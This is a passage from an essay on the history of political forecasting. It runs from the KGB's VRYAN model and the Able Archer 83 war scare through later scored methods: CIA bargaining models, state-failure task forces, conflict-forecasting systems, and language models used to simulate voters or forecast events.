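The Advisory Board thought an accurate version of VRYAN would have shown that the Soviet Union was highly vulnerable. It cited American simulations "approximating" the model, in which the Soviet forces that survived a surprise attack could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. A rating of national strength is a different calculation, because a country with a weak economy can still have well-protected missiles. The simulations suggest that Soviet generals had reason to worry about their vulnerability, but they do not show that VRYAN measured it.

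### Orders that rewarded alarm

Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced the new intelligence effort in 1981. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published two of his speeches from KGB files in Ukraine. In both, he told officers that their objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy," including preparations for a nuclear strike. The KGB sent the first detailed orders to its stations in November 1981.

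In February 1983 Moscow sent a longer order with twenty tasks. Officers were to watch missile depots, blood banks, places where Western leaders might shelter, and the heads of churches and banks. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new. Moscow estimated that only seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself.

The best account of how officers responded comes from Oleg Gordievsky, who worked at the KGB's London station and was secretly a British agent. He said that because Moscow had asked for alarming information, officers sent it even though they did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

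The Board gives several examples. The London station reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance." A junior officer sent another urgent message that month after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. KGB reports usually did not name their sources, so analysts in Moscow could easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. If another station picked up the same story, the second report would look like confirmation.

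None of the London officers working on the subject believed that an attack was coming. Two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken and suggested that their own station's reports were partly to blame. But an officer could expect praise for sending in the blood-donor story and a reminder for sending nothing.

The list of signs kept growing. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents files from the Stasi, the East German security service, which worked closely with the KGB. They include a KGB catalogue from 1984–85 with 292 indicators in five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defense and economic. Officers were to note activity in the White House parking lot and how the National Archives was treating its most important documents. By 1986 the Stasi said it could cover 226 of the indicators, at least partly.

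A list this long will produce warnings in peacetime. If each of the 226 indicators had a 5 percent chance of looking unusual in an ordinary two-week period, about 11 would look unusual on average. An officer who reported only those would give Moscow about 11 signs of approaching war every two weeks. The signs also tend to appear together. A NATO exercise could involve troop flights, protective clothing and new radio procedures, setting off several indicators with a single harmless cause.

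Some of the indicators were sensible. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive thinks the full catalogue makes the effort look more rational than the shorter list Gordievsky published, and notes that the watchers had identified two presidential aircraft equipped for use in a nuclear war. Watching missile depots and military communications might also have given real warning. But Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in the files that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or decided how many would mean an attack. The files mention software problems and plans to process the reports by computer. Markus Wolf, the Stasi's head of foreign intelligence, noted that Soviet computer projects were in danger of never being carried out.

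The extent of the reports' influence on the VRYAN rating is unclear. The Board writes that trivial information from London entered "the data base," but does not say whether this was the model's database. Even if it was, one report would have had almost no effect on a rating built from 40,000 elements.

### Did the rating influence Soviet leaders?

The Board could not tell how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo. It found that the model was apparently not connected to any military plans. It suspected that Soviet leaders would have trusted a computer's results because almost all had trained as engineers, but this was a guess. Kirilenko was an engineer, yet he had seen little use for Glushkov's factory computers.

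The model may have had more influence inside the KGB. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study published by the CIA, reports that in early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a computer program to prepare an estimate, which concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. A few months later Andropov ordered the worldwide watch. American intelligence analysts also thought VRYAN's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

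The timing fits, but Andropov had other reasons to worry, and Soviet leaders could have ordered the same watch without a computer. The Reagan administration was expanding American forces, and NATO was planning to deploy new missiles in Western Europe. Fischer suggests that the watch was partly a response to secret American operations, in which ships and aircraft approached Soviet borders to test the defenses and unsettle the commanders. Soviet leaders also remembered the German surprise attack of 1941.

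Andropov did not fully accept the model's main assumption. In July 1981 he told the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war." He thought Washington wanted superiority so it could force the Soviet Union to give in without fighting, but added that he might be wrong.

The evidence about the model is thin. The Board's sources are mostly blacked out, it often qualifies its statements with "reportedly," and the main information did not reach American intelligence until 1987. Gordievsky separately described a large computer model of the correlation of forces, with numbers and weights, but placed it in the Defense Ministry. His account makes it more likely that some such model existed, but does not confirm the KGB's scale or the rating of 45. The Stasi files contain little about it. Fischer found no weights in them, but this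 does not contradict the Board, because he was looking at the list of indicators rather than the model the Board described.

### Able Archer 83

The best-known dispute about RYaN concerns the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, held from November 7 to 11, 1983. Relations were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people aboard, and American troops had invaded Grenada in October. NATO held the exercise every year to practice nuclear release procedures, but the 1983 exercise used new procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness through several stages of alert.

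The Soviet military reacted more strongly than in earlier years. It put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, moved some nuclear weapons to the units that would use them, and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. From November 4 to 10 it suspended other flights, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. American analysts did not at first find the suspension suspicious because it overlapped with the holiday for the Russian Revolution. Gordievsky said that Moscow also sent an urgent telegram to stations in Western Europe on November 8 or 9, though no copy has surfaced. By his account, it reported an alert at American bases and implied that preparations for a first strike might have begun.

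VRYAN probably played no direct part in this, because a monthly rating based on budgets, labor and natural resources would hardly change during a five-day exercise. At most, years of falling ratings might have made some officials more ready to believe that an attack was possible.

In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that most of the talk of war was propaganda. The Board thought this judgment far too confident. It wanted analysts to estimate both how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to wrongly reject it. Even if they had put the chance that the fear was real at only 20 percent, caution would have made sense, because dismissing real fear as propaganda might lead NATO to provoke a nuclear attack, while mistaking propaganda for real fear might lead it to tone down an exercise unnecessarily.

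The Board concluded that the fear was real, at least among some Soviet leaders, and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger." In 1997 Fischer also judged the war scare genuine.

The historian Simon Miles disputes that the Able Archer exercise nearly led to disaster. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and could not have raised the alarm. He points out that most accounts of a near-disaster go back to Gordievsky. Russian memoirs describe the shooting down of the airliner as the most dangerous moment of the period and do not mention Able Archer.

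The Stasi files support much of this. In February 1983 Viktor Chebrikov, who now headed the KGB, told Mielke that the work was "definitely not finalized." On the day the exercise began, the Stasi recorded the KGB's foreign intelligence chief as saying that no central decisions had yet been made about the work. The KGB created a special division for RYaN only in July 1984, and had filled 50 of its 300 positions. The East Germans did not begin systematic collection until 1985.

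But KGB officers in London had been receiving orders since 1981. An unfinished warning system can still produce false warnings, and may even be more likely to, because nobody has yet worked out how to check the reports. The files show that RYaN had no reliable way to combine its information in November 1983, but its reports may still have had an effect.

Mixing up the model and the reports has confused this argument too. Miles writes that the Board called RYaN a "major factor" in Soviet leaders' perception of Able Archer as cover for an attack. But the passage he cites is about the computer model and the leaders' general fear of a surprise attack, and does not mention the exercise.

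Soviet officers later gave mixed accounts of the period, which the National Security Archive collected. Viktor Yesin, who served in the missile forces, said they went on combat alert during NATO's Able Archer exercise. He and his colleagues knew it was an exercise but could not completely rule out a real strike. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember the name Able Archer and had felt no immediate threat of war, although he had believed the United States might start one. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff remembered frightening moments in 1983 but no sense that an attack was imminent, and thought the KGB might have exaggerated the danger because it did not understand military affairs. Eight days after the exercise, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment. He may have meant it, but he was also campaigning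 against NATO's new missiles.

This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders feared where American policy was heading and that their forces took precautions in November 1983, but weak evidence that the leaders expected an attack that week. Fischer partly came to share this view after reading the Stasi files. He admitted that the tone of the KGB cables had "mesmerized" him and other writers, and now described Soviet leaders as nervous rather than terrified.

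RYaN continued after the fear that had produced it faded. In January 1985 a KGB officer from London tried to discuss it with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with an obscenity. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, later called it "window dressing" and said it amounted to regular reports that no country was about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. The reports continued until at least April 1989. One from September 1987 had the usual title about signs of a surprise nuclear attack but covered NATO's plans to eliminate some of its nuclear missiles.

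## Later political forecasts that were scored

The KGB kept its model's results secret. The Pentagon had a warning system based on news reports, called EWAMS, but its builders did not publish a count of its hits and false alarms. From the 1980s on, more forecasters scored their predictions, and critics checked the scoring. Some impressive scores turned out to be wrong or to mean less than they seemed to, but a few methods did beat a simple baseline.

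### The CIA's bargaining model

In the 1980s the CIA began forecasting foreign governments' decisions with a model designed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. The agency used a commercial version, Policon, and later wrote its own, called Factions. Analysts used the models to forecast what the Philippines would do about American military bases, who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, and whether the 1991 coup in Moscow would succeed. The Pentagon had supported the underlying theory. Bueno de Mesquita's *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011) quotes a 1984 letter in which a DARPA research official called that work "one of the last (and most successful) projects" in the agency's program on political methods.

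Specialists on the country supplied the data. They listed everyone with a stake in the decision and estimated each one's position on a numerical scale, potential influence, and degree of interest in the issue. Influence multiplied by interest gave each participant a number of votes. In this invented example about the Philippine bases, 0 means closing them at once and 100 means keeping them on existing terms:

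| | Position | Influence | Interest | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing groups | 0 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Nationalist senators | 20 | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| President | 70 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Business leaders | 80 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Army | 90 | 60 | 50% | 30 |

Everyone supports whichever option is closer to their own position. In a contest between 20 and 70, the senators and the left cast 92 votes for 20, and the others cast 100 for 70. The president's position, 70, also beats all the others, so it is the first forecast. The program then estimated who could pressure whom into moving, changed the positions and held the vote again, repeating these steps for several rounds.

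A small change in the specialists' estimates can reverse the first forecast. If they rate the senators' influence at 90 instead of 80, the senators have 81 votes, position 20 beats position 70 by 101 votes to 100, and the forecast changes from keeping most of the bases to closing most of them. As with the power ratings in the game POLITICA, the estimates could not be that precise. But analysts could rerun the program with other estimates to see which political changes to watch for, and this was partly why Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who tested the model, valued it.

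### Ninety percent of what?

Feder tested the model more than 1,200 times and found it accurate 90 percent of the time. He described real-time tests on "scores of issues" in a Hoover Institution article, so a single issue may have produced many forecasts. In that case the results were not independent, because one mistake about a country's army could have made many forecasts wrong.

The specialists who supplied the data were also right about 90 percent of the time. Kesten Green, who studies forecasting methods, concluded in 2002 that the model had done no better than the specialists. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replied that Green had left out half of Feder's results. The 90 percent figure counted forecasts that pointed in the right direction, but Feder had also counted "bull's eyes," forecasts that were exactly right. By that measure the model scored about 60 percent,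 twice the specialists' rate, and it was right when the two disagreed.

This is good evidence for the model, because the specialists were its only source of data. They apparently knew more than they could turn into a forecast, and the program was better at combining their knowledge.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose own research had shown how poorly experts predict politics, reviewed three books on forecasting in *Reading tarot on K Street*. He pointed out that a 90 percent hit rate is no achievement when predicting that it will not rain in Phoenix. He also thought it was easy to outperform individual experts, since averaging their forecasts usually does so.

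The CIA's questions were much harder than predicting the weather in Phoenix, but the agency has not released the dates of its forecasts. Predicting the winner of Nicaragua's 1990 election would be much more impressive a year ahead than the night before. It is also unclear whether the model did better than the average of the specialists' forecasts, because the figures Bueno de Mesquita cites compare it only with the specialists themselves.

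He did test a newer version of the model against a baseline that assumed no change. He started with how democratic about 100 countries were in 1980, used no later data, and had the program forecast every year to 2008. The baseline was more accurate during the 1980s, and the model was more accurate after about 1990. He ran this test after the events, with a model he had introduced in 2009, so it was a retrodiction. Many countries became more democratic after the Cold War, so a cruder rule that predicted a slow drift toward democracy might also have beaten the baseline.

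European Union decisions offered a better test because several teams could apply their models to the same cases. Bueno de Mesquita's model did best in a 1994 comparison, but rival models did better in a larger one in 2006. He then reported in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) that his newer version beat most of them on European data. By then another team had a model that he thought might be even better. None of the Cold War projects went through this kind of repeated testing against rival models, which is how a field makes progress.

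CIA analysts never widely adopted the method. Feder attributed this to the agency's culture. He thought the agency expected analysts to write reports and regarded people who used models as "methodologists."

### Seventy-two percent for Brazil

In 1994, at the request of Vice President Al Gore, the government set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics who worked as consultants to the CIA. Like the planners of Project Camelot, they looked for conditions that lead to revolution and civil war in any country. They also compared countries that had collapsed into disorder with countries that had not, which Camelot's planners had not done. *State Failure Task Force Report, Phase III Findings* (Goldstone and Gurr, 2000) reports that the task force's models classified countries headed for failure with 70 to 80 percent accuracy.

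King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, were the first to independently evaluate the task force's forecasts, and found that the published probabilities were much too high. The task force had reported a 72 percent chance of failure for Brazil and 45 percent for Somalia. According to King (2005), in *State Failure*, the correct results from the same model are 11 percent for Brazil and 4 percent for Somalia.

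Because failures are rare, the task force sensibly saved work by collecting data on all of them but on only a sample of the cases without failure. Its mistake was not correcting for this when it calculated the risk. Suppose it kept one in 20 of the cases without failure, and its files held 25 cases that resembled Brazil, of which 18 ended in failure. The failure rate in the files would be 18 out of 25, or 72 percent. But each of the other seven cases would represent 20 real ones, so the true rate would be 18 out of 158, or about 11 percent. EWAMS may have overstated the risk of a crisis for a similar reason.

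King and Zeng considered the task force's data the best in existence. Their correction was easy to make, and they also improved the forecasts by using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples.

The task force's definition of failure also caused problems. King wrote that New Orleans clearly met it after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when a third of the city's police did not report for work. The task force's charter barred forecasts about the United States.

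### Four facts about a country

In 2010 the group, by then called the Political Instability Task Force, published a simpler model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues found that four facts about a country forecast instability about as well as anything else they tried: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbors had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. They had expected to need a different, complicated model for each kind of upheaval.

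Type of government mattered most. The odds of instability were highest in partial democracies split into hostile factions, at more than 30 times those of full dictatorships. James Vreeland objected that the people who coded the data had counted low-level political violence as a sign of factions, so the model was partly using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues then added separate measures of unrest, and the effect of factions hardly changed.

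To test the model, they ranked the world's countries for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only information from earlier years, and checked what happened two years after the date of the data. They treated the riskiest fifth as an alarm:

| | Instability | No instability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| All others | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model caught 18 of the 21 cases, while picking a fifth of the countries at random would have caught about four. But 233 of the model's 251 alarms, or 93 percent, were false. Always predicting stability would have been right 98 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the model.

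The model is more useful for ranking countries by risk than for predicting which ones will become unstable. Countries in the riskiest fifth had about a 7 percent chance of instability, compared with 0.3 percent for the others. This difference could help a government decide where to send more diplomats, but a 7 percent risk is too low to justify evacuating its citizens from every country in the top group. Goldstone, writing for the United States Institute of Peace, advised combining such models with qualitative judgment.

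The test was not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the four facts after studying data through 2003. Four of the 21 cases were new to them, and the model placed three of these in the riskiest fifth.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tried the model on other periods and found that its accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the years its designers used for their test. It did relatively poorly afterward, only partly because of the Arab uprisings of 2011. They found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If they are right, a model can pass a fair test and still stop working a few years later.

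### Experts who agreed to be scored

Many intelligence analysts did not want their forecasts scored. MITRE, a research organization that works for the government, collected their objections. Some argued, as Bestuzhev-Lada had in Moscow, that officials may prevent what a forecast warns of. Others doubted that anyone can measure accuracy when reports contain no definite forecasts. Friedman adds that important events are rare and that the most important judgments are often secret (*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025).

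Analysts can address the complaint about vague forecasts by giving probabilities. Thousands of volunteers did so in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency held in the 2010s. Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won. Its best volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, stayed well ahead of the others year after year. Most of the questions covered the next 6 to 12 months.

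Success in a tournament did not guarantee that officials would use crowd forecasting. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *The Challenge of Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, describe how hard it was to establish the method inside the intelligence agencies.

### Conflict forecasts by machine

DARPA's new Integrated Crisis Early Warning System also used software to code news reports. People had done this work for EWAMS, which made that system expensive to run. Schrodt, who had built event-data systems himself, judged the superforecasters about as accurate as the models from the DARPA project and from the Political Instability Task Force.

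Researchers kept arguing about how much theory a model needs, even after they had more data. In 2020 Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis used machine-coded events to forecast civil wars, and reported that a small model based on theories of escalation did better than models with many more variables. A year later Andreas Beger, Richard Morgan and Michael Ward checked the calculations, found mistakes, and showed that the result depended on an unusual way of smoothing the accuracy curves. With the standard method, several of the less theoretical models did better than the escalation model. They could discover this because the data and code were public, whereas few of the Pentagon's models in 1971 would run at another site.

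The best-known public system is ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. Every month it publishes forecasts of deaths in armed conflict for up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometers wide. A simple forecast of no change is hard to beat, because most places at peace this month will be at peace next month and most wars will continue.

For a 2020 competition, the ViEWS team asked for forecasts of the *change* in deaths in Africa over the following months. It found that a combination of the entries did better than the average entry. This is a modest gain, since the average entry is easier to beat than the best one.

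Entrants in a later competition forecast a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number. Suppose a war has a 90 percent chance of killing 100 people next month and a 10 percent chance of killing 2,000. A forecast of the average, 290, would be wrong in either case and would leave out the risk of 2,000 deaths, which is what an aid agency most needs to know. The organizers compared the entries with simple benchmarks based on recent deaths.

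### The case for simulation

In *The Simulation Manifesto* (2021), Tetlock and the political scientist Ian Lustick called this kind of work "brute-force empiricism," meaning the search for patterns in large amounts of data without much theory. They argued that it can work for questions about the next few months, when the near future resembles the recent past, but is less helpful for distant or unprecedented events, or for judging what would happen if a government acted differently.

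They wanted forecasters to build simulated countries based on explicit theories. Thousands of simulated people might follow rules about when to change their loyalties, and researchers would run the model many times with small differences. If 150 of 1,000 runs included a coup, the researchers could examine what those 150 had in common, then change a policy and run the model again.

Lustick and Tetlock were right that a pattern in past data does not show what a new policy would do. But the 15 percent in this example describes the simulated country. Like the results from RAND's two Ivans, it applies to a real country only if the model's rules are roughly true. Forecasting tournaments could help by testing the model's short-term predictions, although a model might pass those tests and still be wrong about the effects of an untried policy.

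### Language models as voters

Large language models, which are trained on text, gave researchers another way to simulate a population. Simulmatics had sorted old interviews into 480 voter types, whereas a researcher can now describe a person to a language model and ask how that person would vote.

In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, to simulate how people voted. They turned real survey respondents' traits into short life stories and had GPT-3 complete them with a vote. The simulated and actual votes correlated at 0.9 or higher for the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The 2020 result is the most impressive, because GPT-3's training data ended before that election. But the life stories included party loyalty, and simply predicting that people will vote for their own party is also very accurate in American elections.

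In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT rate social and political groups as if it were various survey respondents. Its average ratings were close to those of real people, but its answers varied less. If half the voters rate a candidate at 20 and half at 80, a simulation in which everyone answers 50 has the right average but doesn't show that the voters are divided.

The relations between traits and opinions were also unreliable. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how traits such as age or party affected the ratings. Of these estimates, 48 percent differed significantly from those in the real survey, and about a third of those that differed showed an effect in the wrong direction. The same instructions gave different results a few months later.

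Researchers then tried giving the models more information about each person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. The simulations matched people's survey answers 69 percent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the researchers rated the simulations 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

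In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a harder test. They built "digital twins" of survey panel members from extensive data about each person, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers again varied too little. The twins were more accurate for educated, wealthier and politically moderate people. The detailed personal data helped show how people differed from one another but did little to improve the estimated averages.

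These two results conflict less than they seem to. If 70 percent of people give the same answer to a question, a program that always gives that answer is right 70 percent of the time, even though it doesn't distinguish between people. A correlation measures whether the program's answers track the differences between them. The first kind of accuracy may be enough for a campaign that wants to know the overall result, but a campaign looking for persuadable voters needs the second.

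Language models have done better at predicting how people will react to a message, which is close to what Simulmatics promised in 1959. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was just as high for unpublished experiments, so the model could not simply have memorized the answers. However, the predicted effects tended to be too large. The experiments also measured people's responses right after they read something, and those responses may not last until an election.

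Companies already sell simulated populations. One of them, Aaru, told the news site Semafor in 2024 that it had predicted the vote in a New York Democratic primary to within 371 votes. The consulting firm EY later had Aaru recreate its survey of wealthy investors and reported a median correlation of 90 percent with the real answers. As with Simulmatics' 0.82, estimates with a high correlation can still be consistently too high or too low. Companies can also choose which successes to announce, so customers need to know how many elections and surveys they have tried. A better check would be to publish every forecast before the vote and compare it with an ordinary poll.

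### Language models as forecasters

A language model can also estimate the probability of an event directly, without simulating voters. Researchers first had to deal with a new form of retrodiction, in which a model asked about the 2020 election may "predict" the winner because its training data included the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, including questions about elections, economies and armed conflicts. It grades forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. If a forecaster gives a coup a 20 percent chance, the score is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if the coup happens and 0.04 if it does not.

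In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Language models had already passed the median forecast of the public. The institute extended the trend and estimated that language models would match superforecasters around November 2026.

Unlike a user of EWAMS, an analyst could ask such a model about thousands of pairs of countries every morning, at far less than the cost of human forecasters. But forecasting rare events across that many pairs would still produce many false alarms. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where the current price is already a strong forecast, so a model that can see the price has to forecast more accurately than the price to show that it adds new information.
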